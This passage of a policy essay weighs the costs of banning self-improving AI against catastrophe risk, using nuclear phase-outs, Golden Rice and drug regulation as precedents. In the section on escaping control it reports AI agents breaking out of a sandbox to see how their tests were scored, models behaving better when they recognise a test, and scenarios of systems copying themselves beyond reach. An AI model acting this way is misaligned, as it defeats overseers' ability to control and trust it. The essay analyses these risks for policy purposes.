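A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a severe accident would cost €500 billion. If the closures cost €3 billion a year, they break even by preventing one accident every 167 years. If they cost €8 billion, they must prevent one every 63 years. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for a combined total of more than 14,000 years, with two disasters on the scale of Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, ten reactors would have one about every 700 years. Even if the German risk were four times higher, it would not quite justify the closures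 at the lowest cost estimate. They could be justified if an accident would cost several trillion euros. Officials can at least debate the risk using reactors' operating record, while legislators considering self-improving AI have no such record.

Critics of such estimates dispute what would have happened without the closures. Energy Transition's *Renewables replace nuclear and lower emissions simultaneously* (2019) rejects as "revisionist history" the claim that Germany could have closed coal plants instead. It argues that this claim assumes renewable energy would have grown just as fast without the phase-out. That assumption may not hold, because the same political movement opposed nuclear power and supported wind and solar. The article predates the study, and Deschenes (2022) answers part of the objection in *Out of phase*. He reports that coal and imports still replaced most of the lost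 output when the team allowed for faster investment in renewables, and that the effect lasted through 2019. But electricity models cannot show what German parties would have agreed to if the reactors had stayed open.

Estimates of the harm vary widely. A 2025 preprint, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, estimates 5,800 deaths and 230 million tons of emissions. The campaign group WePlanet (2026) claims 24,000 deaths and 950 million tons by March 2026. Part of the difference is that WePlanet counts all 17 reactors and a longer period. It also assumes that fossil fuels replaced almost all the lost power, 98 percent of it coal until 2023, while the table above shows a large share coming from gas and reduced exports. A legislator who wants to know how much harm a restriction did has to check what each source assumes replaced the lost product.

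### Japan's reactor shutdown

Japan went further than Germany. Its government stopped every reactor within 14 months of the accident, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38 percent in some regions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Shutdown of nuclear after Fukushima caused more deaths than the accident itself* (2019). People used less electricity as a result, including for heating.

In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) studied whether people died because electricity prices rose when Japan shut down its nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident. Prices rose more in regions that had relied more on nuclear power, so the economists could compare how deaths in very cold weather changed in regions with large and small price increases. They attributed about 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 to higher prices in 21 large cities with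 28 percent of the population. If the rest of the country responded in the same way, the total would be about 4,600.

In a summary for the Cato Institute, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, Neidell and colleagues compare the deaths from ending nuclear production with those from the accident, citing 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. They conclude that ending nuclear production probably killed more people than the accident did. This conclusion depends on extrapolating to the whole country, because the estimate without extrapolation, 1,280 deaths, is slightly less than the accident's total of 1,362. That total also includes the evacuation deaths, although the evacuation was itself a precaution. Counting only the radiation deaths would make the shutdown look far worse.

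The comparison no longer appears in the abstract of the revised paper, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, which still makes the narrower and more defensible claim that higher prices led to more deaths in very cold weather. The original figure could be too high, because the government also urged people to save electricity after the accident, and some may have turned down the heating for reasons other than price. It could also be too low, because it leaves out deaths from the pollution of the fossil fuels that replaced nuclear power. Such deaths made up most of the cost in Germany.

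The comparison also doesn't settle whether the shutdown was a mistake. The shutdown was meant to prevent another accident, so the relevant benefit is the number of deaths a future accident would have caused, multiplied by the reduction in its probability. The death toll from Fukushima is evidence about how bad such an accident might be, but the shutdown came too late to prevent those deaths.

### Golden Rice

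Germany and Japan withdrew something people were already using, so economists could observe what replaced it. A ban on fully automated AI research would instead keep a new technology from arriving. The closest precedents are therefore rules that delay new products. The costs of those rules are much harder to measure.

Golden Rice is genetically engineered to produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Researchers made a prototype of the rice in 1999. *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) estimates what India lost because farmers there were still not growing the rice a decade later.

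No country had approved Golden Rice, so they had no harvest data and no comparison group. Instead they used the pessimistic version of an earlier forecast of the rice's effect on public health in India, in which it would have saved about 204,000 years of healthy life annually. They assumed that India could have introduced it in 2002. A ten-year delay then meant the loss of about 2 million years of healthy life, or 1.4 million after they discounted later years at 3 percent. At $500 per year of healthy life, a deliberately low value, the loss is about $707 million.

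Wesseler and Zilberman then asked why a government would accept such a loss. They suggest that it must have feared some other cost of the rice, and they calculated how large the feared cost had to be. Let N be the net benefit of introducing the rice, q the probability that the fears prove unfounded, h the hazard rate at which the question gets settled (the chance per year that an answer arrives, if it hasn't already), and r the discount rate. Waiting is the better choice if the feared cost exceeds

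N × (r + (1 − q)h) / (r + h).

They set N at $2.76 billion, q at one half, h at 0.1 a year (an average wait of ten years) and r at about 3 percent. The fraction comes to 0.61, so a feared cost of $1.7 billion, or about $199 million a year over ten years, would justify the delay. A feared cost smaller than the benefit can justify waiting because the government may learn in the meantime that the danger is real and avoid it altogether. Indian children lost the 1.4 million years of life, but nobody lost the $199 million, which is an inference about the government's fears.

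That loss depends on Golden Rice having been ready in 2002, which Glenn Stone, an anthropologist, and Dominic Glover, a rice researcher, reject. In *Genetically modified Golden Rice falls short on lifesaving promises* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2016), Stone says that the rice had done poorly in Philippine test plots and that its developers had not yet submitted it to the regulator there. Activists had destroyed one small plot out of many. The two also argue that nobody knew how well the beta-carotene would survive storage and cooking, or whether badly undernourished children could use it, and that the Philippines had meanwhile reduced vitamin A deficiency by other means. *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2020) quotes them as calling the 2002 claim "silly". The institute developing the rice had said in 2017 that it still needed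 work.

Part of this dispute is whether regulation caused the technical problems. Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, reply that experienced breeders had expected the rice to be ready in 2002, and that the rules slowed breeding as well as approval. Regulators assessed each genetic insertion separately, at great expense, so the developers concentrated on one and bred it into local varieties step by step. Without those rules, they could have tried many at once. On other treatments, Wesseler and Zilberman say they chose India because they expected vitamin A deficiency to last longer there.

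Both sides may be partly right, and the estimate depends heavily on how much weight each deserves. For each year after 2002 that the rice would have become ready, the undiscounted total falls by about 200,000 years of healthy life. If the rice could not have been ready before 2012 under any rules, restrictions caused no loss of healthy life between 2002 and 2012.

Later events give better evidence that governments can delay the rice. The Philippines approved it for commercial growing in July 2021, but a court revoked the permit in April 2024, according to PhilRice (2024), the government's rice research institute. TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears* reports that the judges cited "conflicting scientific views" and required proof of safety before farmers could grow it. The Supreme Court was still reviewing the decision in December 2025, Manila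 Bulletin (2025) reports. The delay since 2024 therefore has a clear cause, but how many lives were lost to it is still uncertain, because nobody knows how many farmers would have planted the rice.

Forecasts of what AI will do for medicine have the same weakness as the 2002 date. Opponents of a ban have to estimate when a cure would have arrived without the ban, and they will often rely on the developers' expectations. Developers know the most about their technology, but those working on Golden Rice seem to have been too optimistic.

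### Delays in approving drugs

The United States changed its drug laws in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Companies now had to prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman published the classic estimate of the cost in his 1973 paper *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. He used data from before the law to predict that companies would have introduced about 41 new drugs a year without it. They actually introduced about 16 a year after 1962. Peltzman found little evidence that the law had kept many ineffective drugs off the market, and he estimated that consumers' net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on their drug purchases.

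He attributes the whole fall to the law, although other things changed in the 1960s. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas tested this in 1978 by comparing the United States with Britain, which had looser rules. Over the decade, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain, so some of the American decline must have had other causes, such as scientists running out of easy discoveries. The comparison suggests that the American law roughly halved the productivity of research, which is still a large effect but much smaller than the total fall. Counting drugs also gives the same weight to a minor variation on an existing medicine as to a breakthrough.

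More recently, researchers have studied how strict the FDA should be. The agency usually requires a trial that a drug with no effect would have at most a 2.5 percent chance of passing. A stricter threshold keeps out more drugs that don't work, but it also rejects more that do, or requires larger and slower trials. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) looked for the threshold that minimizes the expected harm from both errors, using data on how much death and disability each disease causes.

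Isakov and colleagues found that a 2.5 percent threshold is far too strict for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few treatments. The best threshold is roughly 25 percent, because dying patients lose little by trying a drug that turns out to be useless. For prostate cancer, which is usually less deadly, the best threshold is below 2.5 percent, so the agency is slightly too lenient. The right amount of caution depends on how badly off people are without the new product.

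The economist Alex Tabarrok thinks this understates the cost of caution because the calculation takes the supply of new drugs as fixed. Stricter trials cost more, so companies develop fewer drugs. Others think the FDA gets too much of the blame. Mezher (2017), in *Is FDA Too Slow?*, describes an analysis by Thomas Marciniak, a retired FDA official, and Victor Serebruany, a professor at Johns Hopkins University. They point out that companies let time pass between finishing their trials and applying for approval. Counting this time as regulatory delay overstates what the rules cost.

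### Why estimates are too low or too high

Officials tend to overlook a policy's harms when the victims can't tell that it harmed them. A German who dies of lung disease doesn't know which power station was responsible, or whether it would have been running if the reactors had stayed open. Deschenes thinks this is one reason why 81 percent of Germans supported the phase-out in a 2015 survey. Everyone would know whom to blame for a nuclear accident. Victims of a delayed medicine are even harder to identify, since the drug that would have saved them may never exist. According to the free-market Mercatus Center, fear of blame for drugs that go wrong has made the FDA too cautious. Likewise, nobody could identify the patients who would have lived without a ban on self-improving AI.

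Small losses to many people are also easy to miss. If a ban lowered average income by $900 a year, few people would notice, and fewer would trace the loss to the ban.

Estimates can also be too high, especially those made before a law takes effect. Regulators often have to ask companies what a rule would cost, because companies know their own production best. But a company that wants to avoid the rule has a reason to overstate the cost. Even an honest company may not know how cheaply it could replace a banned product, because it has never had to look for a substitute.

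The phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) is a well-known example. Manufacturers used these chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans and to clean electronics until scientists found that they destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Governments agreed to limit them in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. In *Falling Prices* (1997), the economist Hart Hodges compared official estimates of the cost to the United States. In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency expected that halving CFC production within ten years would cost $3.55 per kilogram. By 1993 the goal had become a complete phase-out by 1996, yet the expected cost had fallen to $2.45 per kilogram. Companies had found some substitutes in as little as two years, though experts had expected the search to take eight or nine.

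One success doesn't prove that regulators always overestimate costs, and people who favor a rule are more likely to remember cases where rules turned out cheap. CFCs were also easier to replace than automated AI research would be. Customers wanted cold food and clean circuit boards and didn't care which chemical was used, so a substitute could give them nearly everything they had before. If Congress banned automated AI research, companies could hire more human researchers, so the ban would cost less than predicted by a forecast that ignored this option. But human researchers are slower, so some of the loss would remain.

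The CFC case also differs in that the substitutes did much less damage to the ozone layer, so they lowered the cost of the law without undermining its purpose. An AI company might instead find a legal way to build equally powerful systems just as quickly. The ban would then cost very little, but it would also remove little of the danger. A legislator who lowers her estimate of C because she expects companies to adapt should ask whether their substitutes would be any safer.

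## How likely self-improving AI is to cause a catastrophe

There are no past cases from which to estimate the danger of self-improving AI, so a legislator has to reason about how a catastrophe could happen. The one that supporters of a ban fear most would take four steps: AI systems would take over AI research, the resulting feedback loop would sharply speed up progress, the new systems would escape human control, and people would never regain it.

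She can estimate the probability of each step, assuming that the earlier steps have happened. For example, the chance of losing control should apply to systems produced by a fast, automated research program, not to the chatbots of 2026. Multiplying the four probabilities then gives the probability of the whole chain.

### Automating AI research

Most of the evidence on this step comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic grades its research work by how much of it Claude does. Claude "leads" a task if it completes most of the work from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve. The share of work that Claude led rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. In more than 90 percent of the work,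 Claude did at least large chunks under close direction. Anthropic also said that Claude did not work fully autonomously in any part of the research the company measured.

Anthropic used its own models to assign these grades, and the shares aren't weighted by the importance of the work. A company could give AI a quarter of its tasks while people keep the few that determine how good the next model is. Some evidence suggests that Claude is improving at those tasks too. When Anthropic compared its models' choices about what a research project should do next with those of human researchers, Mythos Preview's choices were better 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models from 2025.

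OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had set goals of "AI research interns" by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*. In September OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal by its own measurements. Its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take staff days, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*. But people still set the priorities, and more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours needed human help, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). By November OpenAI's researchers were using 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every workday of their own. That ratio doesn't show how much of the progress came from AI, because a workday of AI effort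 can produce a breakthrough or nothing.

Some people inside the companies expect AI research to be fully automated soon. In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark puts the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60 percent or more (Clark 2026). Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include Clark, Pachocki, and two pioneers of modern AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, are more guarded in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. They expect much more automation within a few years and write that full automation in that time "should be taken seriously". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable".

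Clark and Pachocki may be too optimistic about their own technology, as the developers of Golden Rice seem to have been. Independent researchers could provide better evidence by giving AI systems a research project of several months and letting them choose the questions as well as run the experiments. If the systems succeeded, this step would be close to certain. The estimate should fall if the share of work that Claude leads stops rising for a year or two.

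### Whether the loop speeds up progress

In a September 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a model), Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. But in November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI systems were probably contributing. Anthropic has since said it may soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

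These findings don't necessarily conflict. Well-specified tasks are the easiest to train for, so progress on them can double while other abilities improve at the old rate. AI may also have caused only part of the doubling. Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion because, as Pistillo and colleagues point out, the public version leaves out most of the decisive evidence.

A doubling wouldn't prove that the loop can sustain itself either, because a company can also speed up by hiring researchers and buying chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether progress would keep accelerating if the supply of people and chips stopped growing. Better AI helps researchers find better algorithms, which produce better AI, but discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. The loop sustains itself only if AI adds research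 capacity faster than the remaining problems get harder.

Cunningham and colleagues test this with a rough calculation. They estimate that algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research effort has also roughly tripled. So each time efficiency doubles, research effort has to double as well just to keep progress at the same rate. They measure AI's abilities with an index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines the results of many tests. A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to that index. If each point made research about 15 percent more productive, 4.5 points would roughly double research effort, and the loop would just keep itself going. In general, acceleration sustains itself if

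return to research × gain in research effort per index point × 6.5 > 1,

where the return to research is the growth in efficiency divided by the growth in effort (here 1), and 6.5 is the number of index points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7. The threshold is 1/6.5, or about 15 percent per point.

One estimate of the actual gain comes from a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude's score had risen by 16 points since the company released its first coding agent, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9 percent per point, compounded. At that rate, the self-improvement loop would fade without more people and chips.

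Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overstated their gain. In a wider METR survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would be a gain of only 2 to 4 percent per point. But 9 percent is an average over the period, and the gain per point seems to be rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last ten points, the recent rate would be about 15 percent.

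The return to research is also uncertain. Chan and colleagues rely on historical estimates from three fields of AI research, which range from 1.2 to 1.9. At 1.9, the threshold falls to about 8 percent per point, and the estimate of 9 percent exceeds it. So the finding that the loop is not yet self-sustaining could be right, but a plausible change in one poorly measured number reverses it. In a commentary on the paper, published by METR (2026), two of its authors say they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration".

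According to Chan and colleagues, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about 18 months if the return stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and nothing else held progress back. A year of progress at today's speed would then take five weeks. They also list several possible obstacles. Testing a new idea requires computing power, and if experiments have to grow in proportion to the models they are meant to improve, the limited data suggest that better software alone couldn't produce such an acceleration. Some abilities may need data from slow experiments in the physical world, and training a large model can take three months or more.

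In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord shows that growth can't run away toward infinity unless the time needed for each round of self-improvement rapidly approaches zero. Growth could still be faster than exponential, which may be fast enough to be dangerous.

Progress could also come in a short burst, because some improvements have a limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double the program's speed, however good the AI becomes at that job. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) suggests that AI agents do best where ideas take few resources to test, such as in finding better prompts, and worse at the early training of large models, where tests take many. The burst might last longer if better AI also raises economic output and the extra output pays for more research, as in *When Does Automating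 AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026).

In August 2025 METR asked forecasters how likely the growth of effective computing power was to triple in speed by 2029. Effective computing power combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the algorithms. The median expert said 20 percent, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests) said 8 percent. Most of the evidence above is newer than these forecasts. The most useful new evidence would come from a randomized trial that gave some research teams a newer model than others and measured how much more they discovered.

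### Whether the systems would escape control

The concern about self-improving AI is that training doesn't reliably give a system the goals its developers intend, so faster development could produce powerful systems that don't do what people want. The law professor Peter Salib describes a simple case in *Peter Salib on AI Self-Improvement* (Rozenshtein, Salib and Patja, 2024). Researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a video game, and in training there were never more keys than chests. In a game with plenty of keys, it kept collecting them long after it had enough. The reward was correct, but the system had learned a slightly different goal. A more capable system with a slightly wrong goal could do much more harm, and almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computing power and nobody able to switch the system off.

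Salib doubts that an AI capable of improving itself would choose to do so. Like its makers, it couldn't be sure that a smarter successor would share its goals, and if it understood this, it might hold back. But he also notes that companies are deliberately building AI that can improve AI, so the process doesn't depend on what the system would choose.

AI agents have already ignored their limits. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI had given about 1,200 agents a set of hacking tests to complete separately. Chan and colleagues recount that the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board and got onto the internet without permission. METR's investigators concluded that the break-in served mainly to find out how OpenAI was scoring the tests. The break-in is therefore strong evidence that agents will break rules to complete a task, but weaker evidence that they would try to take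 power from people.

Tests of a model's goals offer limited reassurance. Some models can recognize a test and behave better during it. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard evaluations recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones researchers had trained to misbehave. They worry that a flawed system running AI research could pass its flaws on to its successors by altering their training data or the tests meant to catch those flaws. They cite no case of this happening, but companies have only recently given AI enough of the work to make it possible. Pachocki himself has written that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree", where alignment means getting AI to pursue the goals people intend.

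Automated research could also make AI systems easier to control, because they could work on safety as well as capability. But the economist Li Gan points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe. Amodei thinks today's models have made that research far more productive, and if he is right, the probability of losing control could fall even as the systems become more powerful. A good test would be to hide bad goals in several models and ask independent teams to find them. If the teams kept succeeding as models became more capable, there would be much less reason to worry.

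### Whether people could regain control

Every escape so far has been temporary. Pistillo and colleagues class the incidents of 2026 as "bounded" losses of control, which people can contain even if the damage is great, rather than "strict" ones, which people can't contain. In one incident, OpenAI's monitoring software flagged an agent within 15 minutes, a person began looking into it three minutes later, and the company stopped the run two and a half hours after that.

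Such cases show that people can stop today's systems. They are weaker evidence about systems that can copy themselves to computers outside the company and keep running there, which is the kind of lasting network that Chan and colleagues fear. A system like that would need chips, electricity and eventually someone to repair the machines. It could pay or deceive people to help, but each of these needs gives its opponents a chance to cut it off. Even a very intelligent system would take time to build robots and factories to replace human help, since it would still have to run experiments and obtain materials.

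Permanence is the step with the least direct evidence, and people's estimates of its likelihood depend mostly on how much they think intelligence can achieve without an established base in the physical world. Those estimates would rise if a model survived a determined attempt to shut it down in a sealed test network, and fall if very capable models repeatedly failed to do so.

### Multiplying the steps

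Suppose a legislator estimates the chance that AI takes over AI research at 0.3 to 0.9, the chance that progress speeds up sharply if so at 0.2 to 0.8, and the chance that people then permanently lose control at 0.05 to 0.5. The chance of all three happening is 0.3 percent using her lowest values (0.3 × 0.2 × 0.05) and 36 percent using her highest (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5).

Each range spans at most a factor of ten, but the highest product is 120 times the lowest. To break even, the cheaper ban would have to reduce the risk by 0.09 percentage points, which is about a third of the risk at the low end and only a four-hundredth at the high end.

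The middle values of the three ranges are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.275, and their product is about 8 percent. That would be the average risk if her errors on the three steps were unrelated, but they probably aren't. If AI turns out to be better at research than she expects, it will probably also speed up progress more and be harder to control. If there were a 50 percent chance that all three probabilities were at the top of their ranges and a 50 percent chance that all were at the bottom, the average risk would be halfway between 36 percent and 0.3 percent, or about 18 percent.

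The errors could also offset each other. If the same automated research that speeds up progress made AI much easier to control, the two high values would go with the low one, giving 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.05, or 3.6 percent. The opposite case gives 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 3 percent, and the average of the two is 3.3 percent. Her view of how the steps are related can therefore change the answer more than fivefold, even if the ranges stay the same.

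Splitting a risk into more steps can also make it look too small. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith assigned six conditions for a similar catastrophe probabilities of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 percent, which multiply to about 5 percent by 2070. If each of the first five was ten points too low and the sixth condition was certain, the total would be almost 13 percent. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 percent.

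A chain also leaves out every other route to catastrophe. Pistillo and colleagues argue that people could lose control without any explosion in AI progress, by handing over decisions to systems with hidden flaws. The middle values above give a 70 percent chance that research is not automated or that progress does not speed up sharply. If the risk of catastrophe in those cases were 2 percent, it would add 1.4 percentage points to the total. A legislator should count that part separately, because a ban on self-improvement might not affect it.

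### What experts and forecasters estimate

In surveys, people estimate the whole risk directly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in late 2023. It covered 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Ezra Karger and colleagues, 2023) describes months of debate among experts and superforecasters, which the Forecasting Research Institute organized in 2022. The AI Futures Project, a small group that writes scenarios of AI development, gives a far higher number in a worked example that Gan cites, but that number is the group's own judgment, not a survey result.

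| Source | Who | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | AI researchers | Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | 5 percent (median) |
| AI Impacts | AI researchers | Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | No date | 10 percent (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI experts | AI causes extinction, with fewer than 5,000 people left | By 2100 | 3 percent (median) |
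| Forecasting Research Institute | Superforecasters | The same | By 2100 | 0.38 percent (median) |
| AI Futures Project | Its own judgment | People lose control of AI irreversibly | A full-speed takeoff of about 18 months | 75 percent |

The AI Impacts questions cover outcomes that the institute's question leaves out, because people who are permanently disempowered may still be alive. The 75 percent also assumes a takeoff, meaning rapid progress from AI that can do all software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. Someone who accepted that figure but put the chance of such a takeoff at 6 percent (0.3 × 0.2, from the low ends above) would estimate the risk from this route at 4.5 percent, close to the typical answer in the AI Impacts survey. Using the high ends would give 54 percent.

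The wording of a question affects estimates even when the event is nearly the same. Extinction or disempowerment from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction or disempowerment from AI in general, yet the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave the narrower event a median twice as high. Different groups answered the two questions, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but a careful estimate shouldn't double when a cause is added to the question.

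The samples have weaknesses. Only about 15 percent of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited took part, and building AI doesn't make a person good at predicting its effects on society. Superforecasters have proved accurate on questions that resolve within months or a few years. In 2022 the superforecasters in the institute's contest gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, though this doesn't show that they underestimated its danger.

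Averaging these numbers doesn't solve the problem, because averages work well when people make independent errors about the same question, as when a crowd guesses the weight of an ox. Here the questions differ, and many of the respondents have read the same arguments. The result also depends heavily on the method of averaging. In the AI Impacts survey, the median answer to the first question was 5 percent and the mean was 16 percent, because a minority gave very high numbers. The ordinary average of 0.38 percent and 75 percent is about 38 percent, while their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 5 percent.

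More discussion may not bring people's estimates closer together. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Josh Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics discuss the subject for eight weeks. At the end, the median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 percent in the worried group and 0.12 percent among the skeptics. The average of the two, about 10 percent, is far from either group's median.

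Part of the disagreement was about timing. When the researchers asked about a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians were much closer, at 40 percent for the worried group and 30 percent for the skeptics. The skeptics mostly doubted that AI would become powerful enough to cause such outcomes, and act against people, within this century. If AI systems took over AI research by 2028, the skeptics should therefore change their views more than the worried group, because they would have lost one of their main reasons for expecting slow change. Many in the worried group already expect AI research to be automated by then.

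A legislator can treat such differences as a reason to use a range of probabilities instead of one number, and there are decision rules for working with ranges. If she wants a single probability, she has to judge whose reasons are more convincing on each step, because an averaging formula can't make that judgment for her.

### When the estimate itself may be wrong

Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg describe a further problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). When an expert calculates that a disaster has a probability of one in a billion, the number is correct only if the calculation is. The theory might be false, the model might leave something out, or someone might have made an arithmetical mistake. The full probability is

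P(argument sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(argument flawed) × P(disaster if flawed).

If one in a thousand such arguments has a serious flaw, and the disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening when the argument is flawed, then the possibility of a flaw adds one in a million to the total probability. That is a thousand times the expert's figure, so the expert's figure hardly affects the total.

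Careful work sometimes contains serious flaws. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release energy equal to about 6 million tons of TNT. It released the equivalent of about 15 million tons, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not add to the explosion.

The three-step estimate for AI is much less reliable than a physicist's calculation, and the chance that it is wrong matters most to people who think the danger is very small. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the estimate leaves out something important, and that the legislator would put the risk at 5 percent if it did. An estimate of 0.3 percent then rises to 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 5, or about 1.2 percent, which is four times as high. An estimate of 36 percent falls to about 30 percent.

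But the result depends on the 5 percent, which also needs a justification. A skeptic could point out that AI researchers have long promised more than they delivered, and that past predictions of the end of the world have all been wrong. If she put the risk at 0.1 percent whenever her model failed, her estimate would fall slightly, from 0.3 to 0.26 percent. A person who thinks the danger is tiny therefore needs two arguments, one for her estimate and another for why the danger would still be tiny if the first argument were wrong.

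## How much of the danger a ban would remove

A legislator who has settled on a probability of catastrophe still needs to know how much a ban would reduce it, because the break-even test uses that reduction, p0 − p1. A ban could leave much of a large danger in place or even add to it. Suppose the probability is 10 percent without a ban (p0), and a national ban would prevent 60 percent of that danger. Four percentage points would remain, mainly because laboratories in other countries would carry on. If some of the work also moved to a less careful rival, adding 3 points of new risk, the probability with the ban (p1) would be 7 percent. The ban would therefore reduce the risk by 3 percentage points.

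A reduction of 3 points would still justify either of the bans priced earlier, whose thresholds were about 0.09 and 0.46 points. If every risk in the example were one-tenth as large, the reduction would be 0.3 points, which would justify only the cheaper ban. If the move abroad added more than 6 points of danger beyond the original 10 percent, the ban would make a catastrophe more likely and wouldn't be worth having even if it cost nothing.

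In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists 14 ways an AI pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Some would reduce the share of the danger that a ban prevents, some would create new danger, and a few are costs rather than effects on the danger. He calls them "quite plausible" but gives no probabilities, so a legislator can use the list to identify what to examine, but not to estimate how much less danger a ban would remove.

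### Evasion, relocation and military work

The simplest way for a ban to fail is for companies to obey it only on paper. Bostrom warns of "safety theater", rules that add bureaucracy and slow down useful products without reducing the real dangers. Lawmakers can make paper compliance harder by limiting something inspectors can count, such as chips or the computing used in a training run, but these are only rough measures of how dangerous a system is.

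Companies or researchers could also move abroad. Bostrom thinks work might go underground, or shift to less scrupulous developers and less cooperative states. Some supporters of a ban think a national one would achieve little. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want a worldwide halt. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), they estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in perhaps two years. Both estimates are for reaching today's best models, and building something much more powerful could take far longer.

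Relocation could also change how carefully people work. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, more goes into speed, and AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe once it arrives. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off.

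In this model, a ban would be worse if American engineers and money went to many foreign competitors than if they went into something else. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but whether it also makes AGI more dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources and binding commitments by firms can help under some conditions. However, the players in their model are firms, and governments also care about military power.

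If a ban exempted national security, research could move from companies to the armed forces. Bostrom thinks this could bring more work on destructive uses, less public oversight, a greater risk of AI-assisted coups and perhaps less competent safety work. He thinks a verified international ban on all new frontier systems might avoid some of this. But armies dislike foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues would let sensitive sites rely more on automated monitoring and give inspectors less access. That would make countries more likely to sign an agreement, but it would also make secret military work easier to hide.

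### A sudden jump when the ban ends

A ban on large training runs wouldn't by itself stop people from improving chips or algorithms. When the ban ended, developers could use several years of improvements at once. Bostrom fears that the resulting jump would be more dangerous than steady progress, partly because society would have had no practice with the systems in between. In the extreme case, people could eventually build dangerous models on ordinary home computers, and no government could control them.

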